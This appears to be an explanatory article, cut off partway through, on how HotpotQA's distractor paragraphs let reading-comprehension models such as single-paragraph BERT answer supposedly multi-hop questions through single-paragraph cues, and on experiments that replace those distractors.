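# Robustness of reading-comprehension models to changed distractor paragraphs

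## HotpotQA, its distractor paragraphs and its scores

HotpotQA (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018) is a benchmark for a harder version of reading comprehension, the task of reading a text and answering questions about it. It contains about 113,000 questions, most of them meant to require facts from two different Wikipedia articles. In one form of the test, a model gets each question with ten paragraphs. Two contain the facts the question writer had in mind, and the other eight, the distractors, are there to make those two harder to find.

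The meaning of a good HotpotQA score depends on how well the eight distractor paragraphs prevent a model from answering without combining information from different paragraphs. In *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019) trained a model that cannot combine information from two paragraphs. It still scored 67 out of 100, close to the best models of the time. When they changed only the distractors, the same model's score dropped to 47.

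The usual form of the task goes back to SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016). Crowd workers (people who do small paid jobs online) wrote its 107,785 questions on 536 Wikipedia articles. Each question concerns one paragraph, and the answer is always a stretch of words from that paragraph. For example, a model asked what causes precipitation to fall has to pick "gravity" out of a passage on meteorology. Yang and colleagues objected that a model could answer most such questions by matching the question to a single sentence, so a high score was poor evidence that it could reason over anything longer.

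Hence the interest in multi-hop questions, which people write so that a reader must combine facts from two or more paragraphs. Each step of the reasoning is a hop. Mavi, Jangra and Jatowt (2022), in *A Survey on Multi-hop Question Answering and Generation*, offer a formal definition. Given a question q and a set of texts C, there must be a subset P = {p₁, …, pₖ} of C, with k greater than 1, such that

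P ⊨ (a answers q)

where a is the answer and ⊨ means "entails". They set k above 1 to keep out questions that a single text can settle. Read strictly, the formula doesn't manage this: if one text entails the answer, so does any pair of texts that includes it. The missing condition is that no single text will do. Mavi and colleagues do raise it elsewhere, as one of the difficulties facing anyone who builds a multi-hop dataset.

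### Writing the questions

Yang and colleagues found in pilot studies that most pairs of paragraphs have too little in common for anyone to ask a sensible question about both. So they extracted the links from the first paragraph of every article in an October 2017 copy of English Wikipedia. A link from article a to article b gave a candidate pair, with the subject of b as the likely connection. They restricted b to pages in categories they had checked by hand, because a country or a technical standard makes a poor connection. Then they showed the two paragraphs to a worker on Amazon Mechanical Turk, who wrote a question meant to require both and marked the sentences that determine the answer. These two are the gold paragraphs.

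The two gold paragraphs for a bridge question are linked by a bridge entity, which the question does not name. One example in the paper asks when the singer and songwriter of Radiohead was born. The reader has to identify the bridge entity, Thom Yorke, and then find his birthday.

Comparison questions compare a property of two named things, such as which of two basketball players had played for more NBA teams. For these questions, Yang and colleagues drew two entries from one of 42 lists of similar things. Some comparisons need only one article. For example, "Is Iron Maiden or AC/DC from the UK?" can be answered from the Iron Maiden page alone. The researchers therefore had workers write some yes/no questions that need both pages, such as whether the two bands come from the same country. The procedure selected a bridge question about three times in four.

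Some bridge questions have a similar weakness. In the paper's example of checking two properties at once, the question is which former Pittsburgh Pirates player had the nickname "The Cobra". One gold paragraph lists Pirates players and the other gives Dave Parker's nickname. A reader who finds the nickname can answer without checking that Parker played for Pittsburgh.

The researchers sampled questions from their most productive workers and identified the workers whose questions overwhelmingly needed only one paragraph. They put all of those workers' questions, about 18,000 in total, into the training set. A 2018 question-answering model then answered 60% of the remaining questions correctly and with high confidence, and these also went into the training set. The development set and the two test sets, 7,405 questions each, come from the rest. The model therefore answered every question in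 them either incorrectly or without high confidence, but those questions don't necessarily need both gold paragraphs.

### Choosing the distractors

Yang and colleagues added the distractors last, after the questions were finished. They used each question as a search query to retrieve eight paragraphs from Wikipedia by TF-IDF similarity, then shuffled these with the gold pair. TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency) weights each word by how often it occurs in a text, multiplied in the usual form by log(N/n), where N is the number of texts in the collection and n is the number that contain the word. Two texts count as similar if they share heavily weighted words, so a rare place name counts for a lot and "the" for almost nothing. The HotpotQA version also uses bigrams, which are pairs of neighbouring words.

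Because the search for distractors started from the finished question, the question's writer never saw them. A careful writer could make sure that the question needed both of the paragraphs on the screen, but could not check it against the eight distractors, which had not yet been chosen. Yang and colleagues describe no later check of the questions against all ten paragraphs, so nothing guaranteed that a model given all ten would need both gold paragraphs.

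From a sample of 100 questions in the development and test sets, HotpotQA's creators estimated that about 6% could be answered from only one of the two gold paragraphs, although questions were meant to require both. As worded, this estimate covers what the gold paragraphs contain, not how easily the right answer can be told apart from the content of the other eight paragraphs.

This ten-paragraph form of the test is called the distractor setting. In the open-domain, or "full wiki", setting, the model gets no paragraphs and has to search the opening paragraphs of more than five million articles.

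### The bonobo question

Min and colleagues print one bridge question with all ten of its paragraphs. It asks for the former name of an animal, and identifies the animal only by a reserve, the Réserve Naturelle Lomako Yokokala, that exists to protect its habitat. The reference answer is "pygmy chimpanzee". The question writer had two steps in mind:

1. Find the paragraph on the Lomako Forest Reserve, in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, and learn that it protects bonobos. The bonobo is the bridge entity.
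2. Find the paragraph on the bonobo and learn that people formerly called it the pygmy chimpanzee.

Here is what a model actually has in front of it:

| Paragraph | Subject | Kind of thing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (gold) | Bonobo | Animal |
| 2 | Carrière des Nerviens, northern France | Nature reserve with rare plants |
| 3 | Céreste, south-eastern France | Commune known for its fossils |
| 4 | Grand Cote, Louisiana | Wildlife refuge |
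| 5 (gold) | Lomako Forest Reserve | Forest reserve |
| 6 | Guadeloupe National Park | National park |
| 7 | La Désirade, Guadeloupe | Nature reserve with notable geology |
| 8 | La Tortue, off Saint Barthélemy | Rocky islet |
| 9 | Saint Barthélemy | Nature reserve |
| 10 | Île Fourchue, near Saint Barthélemy | Private island |

Only paragraph 1 describes an animal. Some goats live on Île Fourchue, and La Tortue is named after tortoises, but neither paragraph is about these animals. Paragraph 1 is also the only one that contains the word "formerly". A model that uses "former name" and "animal" from the question can therefore find the answer in paragraph 1 without using paragraph 5.

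Features like these are single-paragraph cues, details in one paragraph that reveal the answer. A model that relies on them takes a shortcut, reaching the right answer without the reasoning the question was meant to test. *A Survey on Measuring and Mitigating Reasoning Shortcuts in Machine Reading Comprehension* (2022) attributes shortcuts to statistical correlations in the data, which let a model score well without acquiring all the knowledge the task was meant to require.

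Paragraph 1 does not mention Lomako, so it does not entail the answer, and the question is multi-hop under the formal definition above. The model finds the answer by ruling out the alternatives, so its success depends heavily on which distractors it is given.

The search method probably explains why these eight were so weak. They all contain some form of the phrase "Réserve naturelle", which neither gold paragraph contains. TF-IDF found paragraphs that resemble the *question*, which has many words about a reserve but none about bonobos, because a bridge question leaves its bridge entity unnamed. The search therefore returned paragraphs about other reserves and none about other apes. Min and colleagues point to the same gap in the open-domain setting, where a TF-IDF search on this question misses the bonobo paragraph. They also checked 100 bridge questions by hand and classed 35 as cases of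 weak distractors, mostly because only one candidate was of the right type.

### Exact match and F1

HotpotQA has two main scores for answers. One is exact match (EM), the share of answers identical to the reference answer after normalisation. The scoring script, *hotpot_evaluate_v1.py*, normalises both answers by converting them to lower case and removing punctuation and the words "a", "an" and "the".

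F1 gives credit for overlap. Precision is the fraction of the words in the model's answer that also occur in the reference answer, and recall is the fraction of the reference answer's words that the model produced. Then

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a model answers the bonobo question with "chimpanzee". That word is in the reference answer, so precision is 1, but the reference has two words, so recall is 0.5. F1 is 2 × 1 × 0.5 / 1.5, or about 0.67, while EM is 0. "The pygmy chimpanzee" would get full marks on both. "Common chimpanzee" would get an F1 of 0.5, although it is a different species, which paragraph 1 also names. F1 can therefore give partial credit to a wrong answer that shares words with the right one. On yes/no questions, a wrong "yes" or "no" scores 0.

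The benchmark score is the average over all questions, usually out of 100. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists both measures as the standard metrics for this kind of question answering.

The first model that Yang and colleagues tested scored 45.46 EM and 58.99 F1 on the test questions of the distractor setting. Crowd workers reached 91.40 F1 on a sample of 1,000 questions. In a smaller experiment on the development questions, the model scored 63.58 F1 when given only the two gold paragraphs and 58.28 when given all ten, so the eight extra paragraphs lowered its score by about five points. This small drop fits the suspicion that the distractors were easy to ignore, but it is weak evidence either way because the model scored poorly even with the gold paragraphs alone.

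In the open-domain setting, the same model scored only 34.40 F1. Nearly all of the loss was on bridge questions, where F1 on the development set fell from 59.09 to 30.42, while on comparison questions it fell from 55.05 to 50.70. Comparison questions, unlike bridge questions, usually name both things to look up. A low open-domain score can therefore result from a failed search alone, so it is a poor guide to whether a model can combine two paragraphs once it has them.

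Scores in HotpotQA's distractor setting rose quickly. The best F1 on the leaderboard was close to 70 by March 2019, and the system in *End-to-End Beam Retrieval for Multi-Hop Question Answering* (2023) reached 85.04 that August. The benchmark is still in use. *KGCaRe* (2026), for example, tests its method on 500 of the development questions.

An answer score doesn't measure how a model reached its answer. HotpotQA also scores models on picking out the supporting sentences, which comes closer. But in the first model, a separate classifier picked those sentences, so a model built that way could identify the right ones and still take its answer from a cue.

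### A forerunner on SQuAD

Jia and Liang (2017) had already tested robustness to misleading text in single paragraphs. In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, they added one misleading sentence to the end of a SQuAD paragraph and left the question and answer unchanged. To make the sentence, they changed key words in the question, invented an answer of the right type, and combined the two into a statement; crowd workers then fixed the grammar. For example, one question asks which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, and the paragraph says it was John Elway. One model answered correctly at first, but changed its answer to Jeff Dean after the researchers added a sentence about a quarterback of that name who wore number 37 in "Champ Bowl XXXIV". Across sixteen models, the average F1 fell from 75.4 to 36.4.

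People's scores fell too, from 92.6 to 79.5, but the test used whichever of up to five added sentences lowered the score most, so an ordinary slip on any one of them counted as a failure. With one sentence chosen at random, people scored 89.2, while the sixteen models averaged about 47. Jia and Liang also retrained one model on paragraphs with such sentences added, and its score under attack rose from 34.8 to 70.4. When they moved the sentence to the front of the paragraph and used different fake answers, the retrained model scored only 39.2. It had apparently learned to ignore last sentences and a handful of fake names.

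HotpotQA makes a similar test possible without adding any text, since eight of the ten paragraphs are replaceable by design. In a distractor replacement, the experimenter keeps the question, the answer and the gold paragraphs and changes only the distractors. If a paragraph about another animal that used to have a different name replaces the one about the Louisiana refuge, a model that reaches the bonobo through Lomako can still find the answer the same way, but a model that was looking for the only animal now has two to choose from. The experiments are meant to measure how many of the right answers on HotpotQA come from combining the two gold paragraphs, and how many come from cues that work only with the original eight distractors.

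## Models and people given one paragraph at a time

To find out how many HotpotQA questions need two paragraphs, Min and colleagues built a neural network that could never use two together and counted how many questions it still got right. They then hid a gold paragraph from human readers to see how much worse they did without it. They left the distractors unchanged in both experiments.

### Single-paragraph BERT

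BERT is a language model that Google released in 2018. Researchers take the general-purpose network and train it further on a task of their own. Min and colleagues turned it into a single-paragraph model, one that scores each paragraph separately and so cannot combine two. It works like this:

1. The input is the question followed by one paragraph, with a separator between them. BERT turns every token (a word or a piece of one) into a list of numbers that depends on the tokens around it.
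2. The model merges these lists into one by keeping the largest value in each position. From the merged list it calculates four scores: y_span, y_yes, y_no and y_empty. The first three stand for the possible kinds of answer, which are a stretch of words from the paragraph, "yes" and "no". A high y_empty means that the paragraph probably contains no answer.
3. A separate calculation gives every token a probability of starting the answer and a probability of ending it. The stretch with the highest product of the two is the paragraph's candidate.
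4. After doing this for all ten paragraphs, the model takes its answer from the paragraph with the lowest y_empty. Whichever of the other three scores is highest there decides between the candidate stretch, "yes" and "no".

In training, the target for y_empty was 0 for a paragraph that contained the answer and 1 for any other.

The model scores each of the ten paragraphs separately, and the scores are compared only in step 4. When it scores the bonobo paragraph, it has no access to the one about the Lomako reserve or to the other eight, so it can't use the fact that the bonobo is the only animal in the set. It gives a low y_empty to a paragraph about an animal with a former name, and the answer is correct because no other paragraph gets a lower one.

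The single-paragraph model scored 67.08 F1 on the development questions. In early March 2019, the best systems on the leaderboard were QFE at 68.06, DFGN + BERT at 68.49, DecompRC at 69.63 and BERT Plus at 69.76. GRN was just below the single-paragraph model at 66.71. The leaderboard uses hidden test questions, but this hardly affects the comparison, since HotpotQA's first model scored nearly the same on both sets.

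A more serious worry is that BERT read better than most earlier networks, and that this made up for its weaker reasoning. A fair comparison is with DecompRC, which also uses BERT but carries information from one paragraph to another. It splits a question into two simpler ones, answers the first, and inserts that answer into the second. For example, to answer which team the most valuable player of the 2015 Diamond Head Classic plays for, it first looks for the player (Buddy Hield) and then for his team. *Multi-hop Reading Comprehension through Question Decomposition and Rescoring* (Min, Zhong and colleagues, 2019), a separate paper with the same first author, compares DecompRC with single-paragraph BERT on the development questions. DecompRC scored 70.57, so its extra steps added about three and a half points.

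They also looked at where those points came from. They trained three more copies of the single-paragraph model on nothing but single-hop questions, taken from SQuAD and from the easy part of HotpotQA's training set. All three copies got at least part of the answer on 3,426 of the 7,405 development questions. Here are the F1 scores on those questions and on the other 3,979:

| Model | The 3,426 questions | The other 3,979 | All |
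|---|---|---|---|
| DecompRC | 84.31 | 58.74 | 70.57 |
| Single-paragraph BERT, trained on all of HotpotQA's training set | 82.98 | 53.38 | 67.08 |
| Single-paragraph BERT, single-hop training only | 87.21 | 29.64 | 56.27 |

The 29.64 is low by construction, because these are the questions that at least one of the copies failed. The 53.38 above it is harder to dismiss, because it comes from a model that still can't combine paragraphs, on questions that simple reading had failed to answer, and it is only about five points below DecompRC's score. Part of the rise from 29.64 to 53.38 must come from the way the questions were selected, since almost any other model would do better on them than the one that had failed them. But training on HotpotQA's own questions also raised the overall score by eleven points, without teaching the model to combine two paragraphs.

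### Five words of the question

Min and colleagues suspected that a model given one paragraph at a time relied heavily on the kind of thing a question asks for. To test this, they cut every question to five tokens, starting from its wh-word ("what", "who", "which" and so on). The bonobo question becomes "What is the former name", which mentions neither the reserve nor the animal. Another question, about the woman who played Corliss Archer in the film *Kiss and Tell*, becomes "What government position was held". Both shortened questions still describe the answer but contain no clue to the bridge entity.

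Single-paragraph BERT scored 52.13 F1 on the shortened questions. It had lost about 15 points and kept more than three quarters of its score.

In *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Easier?*, Sugawara, Inui and colleagues (2018) tested a model on twelve datasets with questions cut to their first few tokens. One SQuAD question asks when hackers got into the Sony Pictures e-mail system. The passage contains only one date, November 2014, so the word "When" is enough to find the answer. This example was not typical of SQuAD, where the model scored 77.2 F1 with full questions, 44.6 with the first four tokens and 14.9 with only the first. But on QAngaroo, a dataset built for multi-hop reasoning, keeping only the first token lowered the model's score by less than two points. A QAngaroo question is a database entry with a gap in it, and its first token names the relation, such as "country_of_citizenship",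 which reveals the type of answer.

On HotpotQA, however, a question word such as "what" is nearly useless by itself, while a longer fragment such as "what government position was held" helps a great deal. In *Assessing the Benchmarking Capacity of Machine Reading Comprehension Datasets*, Sugawara, Inui and colleagues (2019) ran a larger version of BERT on HotpotQA questions with everything but the question words deleted. Its F1 dropped from 63.6 to 15.0, hardly better than the 10.0 it got with no question at all. The longer fragments were tested in a separate experiment with a different model, and the larger model had a lower score to begin with, so the difference between the two results should be treated with caution. Still, the useful information seems to be in the few words after the question word, which describe fairly precisely what to look for.

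### One sentence at a time

At about the same time, Chen and Durrett (2019), in *Understanding Dataset Design Choices for Multi-hop Reasoning*, cut the evidence up more finely. Their models score every sentence without access to any other sentence. The simpler of the two turns the question into a vector h_q and sentence i into a vector h_i, and calculates

S_i = h_iᵀ W h_q

where W is a table of weights that the model learns. A standard function (softmax) then turns the scores into probabilities, and training pushes up the total probability of the sentences that contain the answer. The other model, Factored BiDAF, compares the question and the sentence word by word before it produces a score. Neither has to give the answer itself. Each picks one sentence, and the choice counts as correct if the answer is somewhere in it.

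A random choice would be correct for 5.4% of HotpotQA questions. The simple model was correct for 45.4% and Factored BiDAF for 57.2%. On SQuAD, where hardly any question needs more than one sentence, the two models were correct for 70.0% and 88.0%.

Chen and Durrett concluded that more than half of the questions do not require multi-hop reasoning, and called their method a rough estimate. They say the estimate may be too high because some sentences contain several plausible answers, and only information from elsewhere can settle which is right. They expect this to affect a minority of questions. The scoring is also lenient, since it counts a sentence that happens to mention the answer even if the sentence provides no evidence for it.

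Their example asks for the city where the Oberoi family's hotel company has its head office. A model is meant to get from the family to the Oberoi Group, and from there to Delhi. But the sentence about the Oberoi Group describes it as a hotel company with its head office in Delhi. This repeats most of the question, so a model can go straight to that sentence.

Repeated words like these probably don't account for most of the 57.2%. When Sugawara and colleagues kept only the sentences that shared the most words with the question, BERT's F1 fell from 63.6 to 16.9 on HotpotQA and from 91.5 to 68.5 on SQuAD. In a bridge question, many of the words usually describe the bridge entity, so the best match is often the paragraph that introduces that entity rather than the one with the answer. *Verification Without Sufficiency* (2026) found the same pattern with a modern similarity measure on 543 HotpotQA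 bridge questions. The measure scored 0.927 at separating the bridge paragraph from the distractors, but only 0.796 at separating the answer paragraph from them. A model that had learned only to match words would often choose the Lomako paragraph.

The type of answer is the better candidate, and another of Chen and Durrett's experiments supports it. They made a multiple-choice version of HotpotQA by adding nine random entities from the paragraphs to each right answer. A model given only the question and the ten options chose correctly 68.01% of the time. Two models that also got the paragraphs reached 70.01% and 68.75%. Chen and Durrett point out that random options make the test easy, because many are the wrong type of answer. But the result shows how often a model can choose correctly by matching questions to types of answers.

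### People with one gold paragraph missing

Min and colleagues then gave 200 bridge questions from the development set to graduate students in natural language processing. One group saw each question with its usual ten paragraphs and scored 87.37 F1. A different group saw nine paragraphs, without the gold paragraph meant to lead to the answer. They still had the eight distractors and the gold paragraph containing the answer, and scored 82.06 F1.

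According to the paper's abstract, people can "answer over 80% of questions" with a paragraph withheld. However, the 82.06 behind this claim is an average F1, which gives partial credit to answers such as "chimpanzee". The share of answers that exactly matched the reference is therefore at most 82.06%, and probably lower.

The comparison between the groups is more informative. The group given only half of the intended evidence scored about five points lower than the first group, whose own score was well below 100. Some of that gap may reflect differences between the people in each group, and with 200 questions chance plays a part too. The second group also had a slightly easier task because they had one paragraph fewer to search. Finally, some of the graduate students will have known relevant facts without reading them in Wikipedia, such as which city a famous university is in.

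Withholding a paragraph in this way works best when only one of the two gold paragraphs contains the answer. This is usually the case. *Verification Without Sufficiency* counted 502 such questions in a sample of 700 from HotpotQA.

*XHotpotQA* (2026), a version of the benchmark that mixes languages, includes a fuller form of the experiment. For a question q with a bridge paragraph b and an answer paragraph t, it compares a model's score M on four inputs:

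gain = M(q, {b, t}) − max{ M(q, {b}), M(q, {t}), M(q, ∅) }

The model gets both gold paragraphs, only the bridge paragraph, only the answer paragraph, or neither (∅). The gain is its score with both paragraphs minus its best score in the other three conditions. Min and colleagues measured two of these conditions, with the distractors left in, and found a difference of 5.31 points. Measuring the other two could have lowered the gain but not raised it, because the formula subtracts the best score among the incomplete inputs.

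The input with neither paragraph shows which questions a model can answer from memory. This is a bigger concern with today's large language models than with the models of 2019. *GRASP* (2026), which compares the cost of search systems on three multi-hop benchmarks, gives almost no weight to questions that the language model already answers from memory. If a large language model answers correctly from one gold paragraph, it may have used a cue in the paragraph or answered from memory.

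### Sorting 100 bridge questions

Min and colleagues manually sorted 100 bridge questions, each with its ten paragraphs, into classes to find out why one paragraph is so often enough.

They judged 27 of the questions to be multi-hop. One of these asks which city has the university where Ralph Hefferline was a psychology professor. The distractors include other universities, so a reader can't tell which city is meant without finding out where Hefferline taught.

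Another 35 had weak distractors, like the bonobo question. The paper's example is the question about Corliss Archer. Only one of the ten paragraphs describes an actress who held a government position, so the reader can ignore the film. Wikipedia as a whole describes many such actresses, so answering the same question from all of Wikipedia might well require both steps.

The 26 questions with redundant evidence contain conditions that a reader can skip. One asks which American industrialist, known as the father of modern American shipbuilding, founded the Kaiser Ventures corporation. The company had only one founder, so a reader who finds his name can answer the question without using the shipbuilding detail.

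Another 8 questions needed only one step. For example, a single sentence is enough to answer when the band Poison released the album "Shut Up, Make Love". Min and colleagues excluded the last 4 questions because the reference answer was wrong or ambiguous.

| Class | Share | 95% range | With ideal distractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-hop | 27% | 19–36% | Still multi-hop |
| Weak distractors | 35% | 26–45% | Could become multi-hop |
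| Redundant evidence | 26% | 18–35% | Still single-hop |
| Non-compositional | 8% | 4–15% | Still single-hop |
| Faulty | 4% | 2–10% | Unusable |

The ranges account for chance in which 100 questions were sampled. They are too wide to say confidently, for example, that weak distractors are a bigger problem than redundant evidence.

The last column matters most for repairing the benchmark, because better distractors can only help with the 35%. A paragraph about another actress in government would make the Corliss Archer question harder, but a paragraph about another industrialist would not help with the Kaiser Ventures question, since that industrialist did not found the company. Even if every weak distractor were replaced by a perfect one, about 62% of bridge questions would be multi-hop and 34% would still be answerable from one paragraph. Perfect distractors are also hard to find, and single-paragraph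 BERT regained much of its score after retraining on harder ones.

This also limits what replacing distractors can detect. A model that answers the Kaiser Ventures question from a single paragraph can keep doing so whatever the other paragraphs contain. Its score doesn't drop, so it looks robust even though it hasn't combined information from different paragraphs.

The 27% multi-hop figure is far lower than two other counts suggest. Yang and colleagues classed only about 6% of their own sample as answerable from one gold paragraph. Min, Zhong and colleagues, in a study from the same year that shared three researchers with the 27% study, classed 184 of 200 development questions as requiring multi-hop reasoning. Sampling error can't produce a gap that large. The two studies were probably judging different things. For DecompRC, the researchers needed to know whether a question has parts, so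 that a system could split it. In the sorting that produced the 27% figure, they asked whether a reader given these ten particular paragraphs has to use more than one of them. The Corliss Archer question has two parts whichever paragraphs come with it, but only some sets of paragraphs make a reader take two steps to answer it.

Questions with redundant evidence are harder to classify, because the disagreement is about what it means to answer a question. The paragraph on Kaiser Ventures names a founder, but it need not establish that he was the father of modern American shipbuilding, which is a premise of the question. A reader who accepts that premise can answer from this paragraph alone and needs the other only to verify it. Yang and colleagues counted questions that check several properties of one thing as multi-hop, and 15% of their sample was of this type. Min and colleagues' stricter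 count is more useful for measuring what a model does, because a model gets no credit in its F1 score for checking.

The sorting and the experiment with the graduate students don't fully agree. If 27% of bridge questions needed the missing paragraph, and readers without it had to guess between two or three options, their score should have dropped by about 13 to 18 points, but it dropped by five. The students may have known some of the answers or guessed better than chance, or the true share of multi-hop questions may be at the lower end of the range.

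### Another count of shortcuts

In a smaller count, Jiang and Bansal (2019), in *Avoiding Reasoning Shortcuts*, read 50 bridge questions from the development set and found a shortcut in 26, or 52%. Allowing for sampling error, the range is 39% to 65%. By comparison, Min and colleagues' three single-hop classes add up to 69%.

The two groups were looking for slightly different things. Jiang and Bansal use "shortcut" to mean that a model can find the answer by matching words from the question to a sentence, without taking the first reasoning step. One of their example questions is what the father of the goalkeeper Kasper Schmeichel was voted to be by the IFFHS, a football statistics body, in 1992. The model is supposed to identify the father, Peter Schmeichel, first. But it can match "voted", "IFFHS" and "1992" directly to the sentence containing "World's Best Goalkeeper", because no distractor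 mentions anyone else who won such a vote.

They also considered whether a single distractor could state the whole answer, for example by saying that Kasper Schmeichel's father won the vote, but found no cases of this. A Wikipedia article on one subject rarely goes into the details of another. So the problem with HotpotQA's distractors is that they contain too little that could mislead.

The two papers seem to contradict each other about the Corliss Archer question. Min and colleagues use it to illustrate weak distractors, while Jiang and Bansal recommend it as an example for question writers because a shortcut is harder to find. Both have a point. The last part of the question, "what government position", contains few words that a model could match to a sentence, which is Jiang and Bansal's concern. But it does specify a type of answer, and that was enough to find the answer among those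 ten paragraphs. Jiang and Bansal add that a distractor could easily remove the shortcut by mentioning a government position that someone else held. The shortcut in their Schmeichel question would be harder to remove this way, because the distractor would need to report another vote by the same body in the same year.

They also found questions that could not be fixed. One asks who produced the film that was Jennifer Kent's directorial debut. A single gold paragraph says that *The Babadook* was her debut as a director and names the producers. Adding to the other nine paragraphs cannot make this question require two steps unless a new paragraph contradicts the answer.

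### Why comparison questions resist

All of this concerns bridge questions, which make up about four fifths of the development set. Min, Zhong and colleagues report that single-paragraph BERT scored 69.41 F1 on bridge questions and 57.81 on comparison questions.

That second figure is worse than it looks. Most comparison questions offer two possible answers, either "yes" and "no" or the names of the two things compared, so a model that guesses will be right about half the time. To see where the model did better than guessing, Min and colleagues sorted the comparison questions automatically, with rules that pick out the two names and the operation that connects them:

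| Class | Example | Share | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-hop | Whether Arthur Conan Doyle or Penelope Lively was born first | 45% | 54.46 |
| Depends on the facts | Whether *Hot Rod* and *The Memory of Our People* are both magazines | 36% | 56.16 |
| Single-hop | Whether Henry Roth or Robert Erskine Childers was the English writer | 17% | 70.54 |

The rules could not place the remaining 2%.

Conan Doyle's paragraph gives his date of birth, but the reader also needs Lively's to answer the question. A model that scores the paragraphs separately never has both dates at once. At most, it can learn that people with early dates of birth tend to be the right answer to "who was born first", which may be how it gets a few points above 50.

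The magazine question needs only one paragraph if *Hot Rod* turns out not to be a magazine, because the answer is then "no". If it is one, the reader has to look up the other title. The question about the English writer needs only one paragraph either way. If Roth's paragraph says he was English, the answer is Roth, and otherwise it must be Childers. Yang and colleagues worried about such questions when they designed the dataset, and the model's score of 70.54 suggests that the worry was justified for about one comparison question in six.

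A bridge question can fail to test reasoning across paragraphs because one paragraph contains the whole answer, and a reader may find it there by chance. For most comparison questions, no single paragraph contains the answer. Jiang and Bansal note that Wikipedia rarely states, for example, that one person is a year older than another, and they left comparison questions unchanged in their experiments for this reason.

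Full training on HotpotQA still nearly doubled single-paragraph BERT's score on comparison questions, from 30.40 F1 to 57.81. The copies that scored 30.40, far below a coin toss, had seen only single-hop questions and had little practice with questions answered by "yes", "no" or one of two given names. A model could score about 57.81 by learning the form of the answer and then guessing, so a gain of 27 points on this reasoning benchmark can come with very little reasoning.

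### What a model can do and what it does

How much does the success of single-paragraph BERT tell us about the other systems on the leaderboard? Less than one might think. Sugawara and colleagues set out the logic in their 2019 paper. Take a question x with the right answer y, a model f, and a change σ that removes whatever a certain skill would need. In this case, σ breaks up the evidence so that no two paragraphs are ever available together. If

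f(x) = y and f(σ(x)) = y

then the question is solvable without the skill. One model is enough to establish this, because it is a claim about the question. (On a question with two options the model may just have been lucky, so it takes a score well above chance over many questions to be sure.)

But when f fails on σ(x), another model might still succeed, so the failure does not prove that the question requires the skill. This is one reason to treat the 67 as a lower bound on the score models can reach on HotpotQA without the skill. A better single-paragraph model would presumably have scored higher.

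How one model answers a question also doesn't show how a different model answered it. DecompRC and single-paragraph BERT score almost the same on the 3,426 questions that simple reading can solve, 84.31 and 82.98. DecompRC may find the answer "bonobo" through the Lomako reserve and single-paragraph BERT by looking for an animal, and the benchmark would give both full marks. A system with access to all ten paragraphs at once is even harder to judge, since it could use either method or switch between them from question to question.

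In *Is Multihop QA in DIRE Condition?*, Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2020) argue that the experiments by Min and colleagues and by Chen and Durrett showed that some models can "cheat", but left open how far current models do so. To find out, an experimenter has to change what a current model reads and see whether its answers change.

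## Replacing the distractors with other Wikipedia paragraphs

Two 2019 papers by Sewon Min and colleagues replaced HotpotQA's distractors but kept the questions, answers and gold paragraphs. Min, Zhong and colleagues, who built DecompRC, reran the benchmark's search and used different results. Min, Wallace and colleagues looked for the paragraphs most likely to fool their model. Both papers tested single-paragraph BERT, which scores each paragraph separately. They report identical scores for it on the unchanged benchmark, so it was almost certainly the same trained network. The model lost 33% of its F1 in one test and 30% in the other.

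### A second draw with the same search

Min, Zhong and colleagues ranked Wikipedia paragraphs by their TF-IDF similarity to the question, as HotpotQA's creators had done, and took eight that were not among the original distractors. They say in a footnote that they chose paragraphs that do not change the right answer, but they don't explain there how they checked this. They did not retrain any of the models.

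This looks like an easy test. The first search had already taken the paragraphs most similar to the question, so the replacements presumably came from further down the ranking. For the bonobo question, that probably means eight more nature reserves. Nobody had selected the new paragraphs to be misleading. Even so, every model's F1 dropped:

| Model | Original distractors | New distractors | Points lost |
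|---|---|---|---|
| Single-paragraph BERT, trained on all of HotpotQA's training set | 67.08 | 44.68 | 22.40 |
| Single-paragraph BERT, single-hop training only | 56.27 | 49.64 | 6.63 |
| DecompRC | 70.57 | 59.07 | 11.50 |
| DecompRC, single-hop training only | 61.73 | 58.30 | 3.43 |

Replacing the distractors reversed the ranking of the two BERT models. With the original distractors, the model trained on all of HotpotQA scored 10.81 points higher than the one trained only on single-hop questions. With the new ones, it scored 4.96 points lower, so the extra training helped only when the original distractors were kept.

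Min, Zhong and colleagues explain that the single-hop versions lost less because they had no chance to exploit the distribution of the data. This is probably mostly right, but incomplete. The single-hop versions had trained on the easy part of HotpotQA, so they had seen some of its data, and the BERT version still lost 6.63 points. The single-hop versions also had two other advantages. Their reader was an ensemble of three networks that answer jointly, which tends to be steadier than one network. Its training also included SQuAD questions with zero, two or four extra paragraphs that the researchers had retrieved from Wikipedia, so it had trained on more than one kind of distractor.

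Neither paper isolates what the fully trained BERT had learned about the old distractors. It had many to learn from, since HotpotQA's training set has about 90,000 questions and therefore around 700,000 distractor paragraphs. The training target for nearly all of them was "no answer here", so any feature that separates gold paragraphs from distractors would have helped. For example, many gold paragraphs came from the hand-checked categories of pages, and a network could learn what such pages look like without learning anything about the question.

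### How DecompRC splits a question

DecompRC lost about half as many points as BERT. It uses the same kind of reader but gives it simpler questions. One HotpotQA question asks which company developed the video game in which Alice David is the voice of Lara Croft. DecompRC handles it like this:

1. A network based on BERT marks a few points in the question. It turns the n words into a table of numbers U, with one row per word, and calculates Y = softmax(UW), where W is a table of learned weights. The entry Y_ij is the probability that word i is the j-th point. The system picks the points, in order, whose probabilities have the highest product.
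2. Fixed rules copy the marked stretches and edit them lightly. The first sub-question becomes "Alice David is the voice of Lara Croft in which video game?" The second asks which company developed the answer to the first.
3. The reader answers the first sub-question. The system inserts the name of the game into the second, and the reader answers that too.
4. The system also tries the other ways of splitting a question, and it tries the question unsplit. Another network, the scorer, reads each candidate answer together with the paragraph it came from and estimates the probability that it is right. The most probable answer wins.

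The split in this example is called bridging. An intersection split turns two conditions on the same thing into two questions, and a comparison split creates separate questions about a property of two things, then compares the answers. To train the splitting, the researchers marked up only 400 questions by hand, 200 each for bridging and intersection, and generated the comparison examples automatically.

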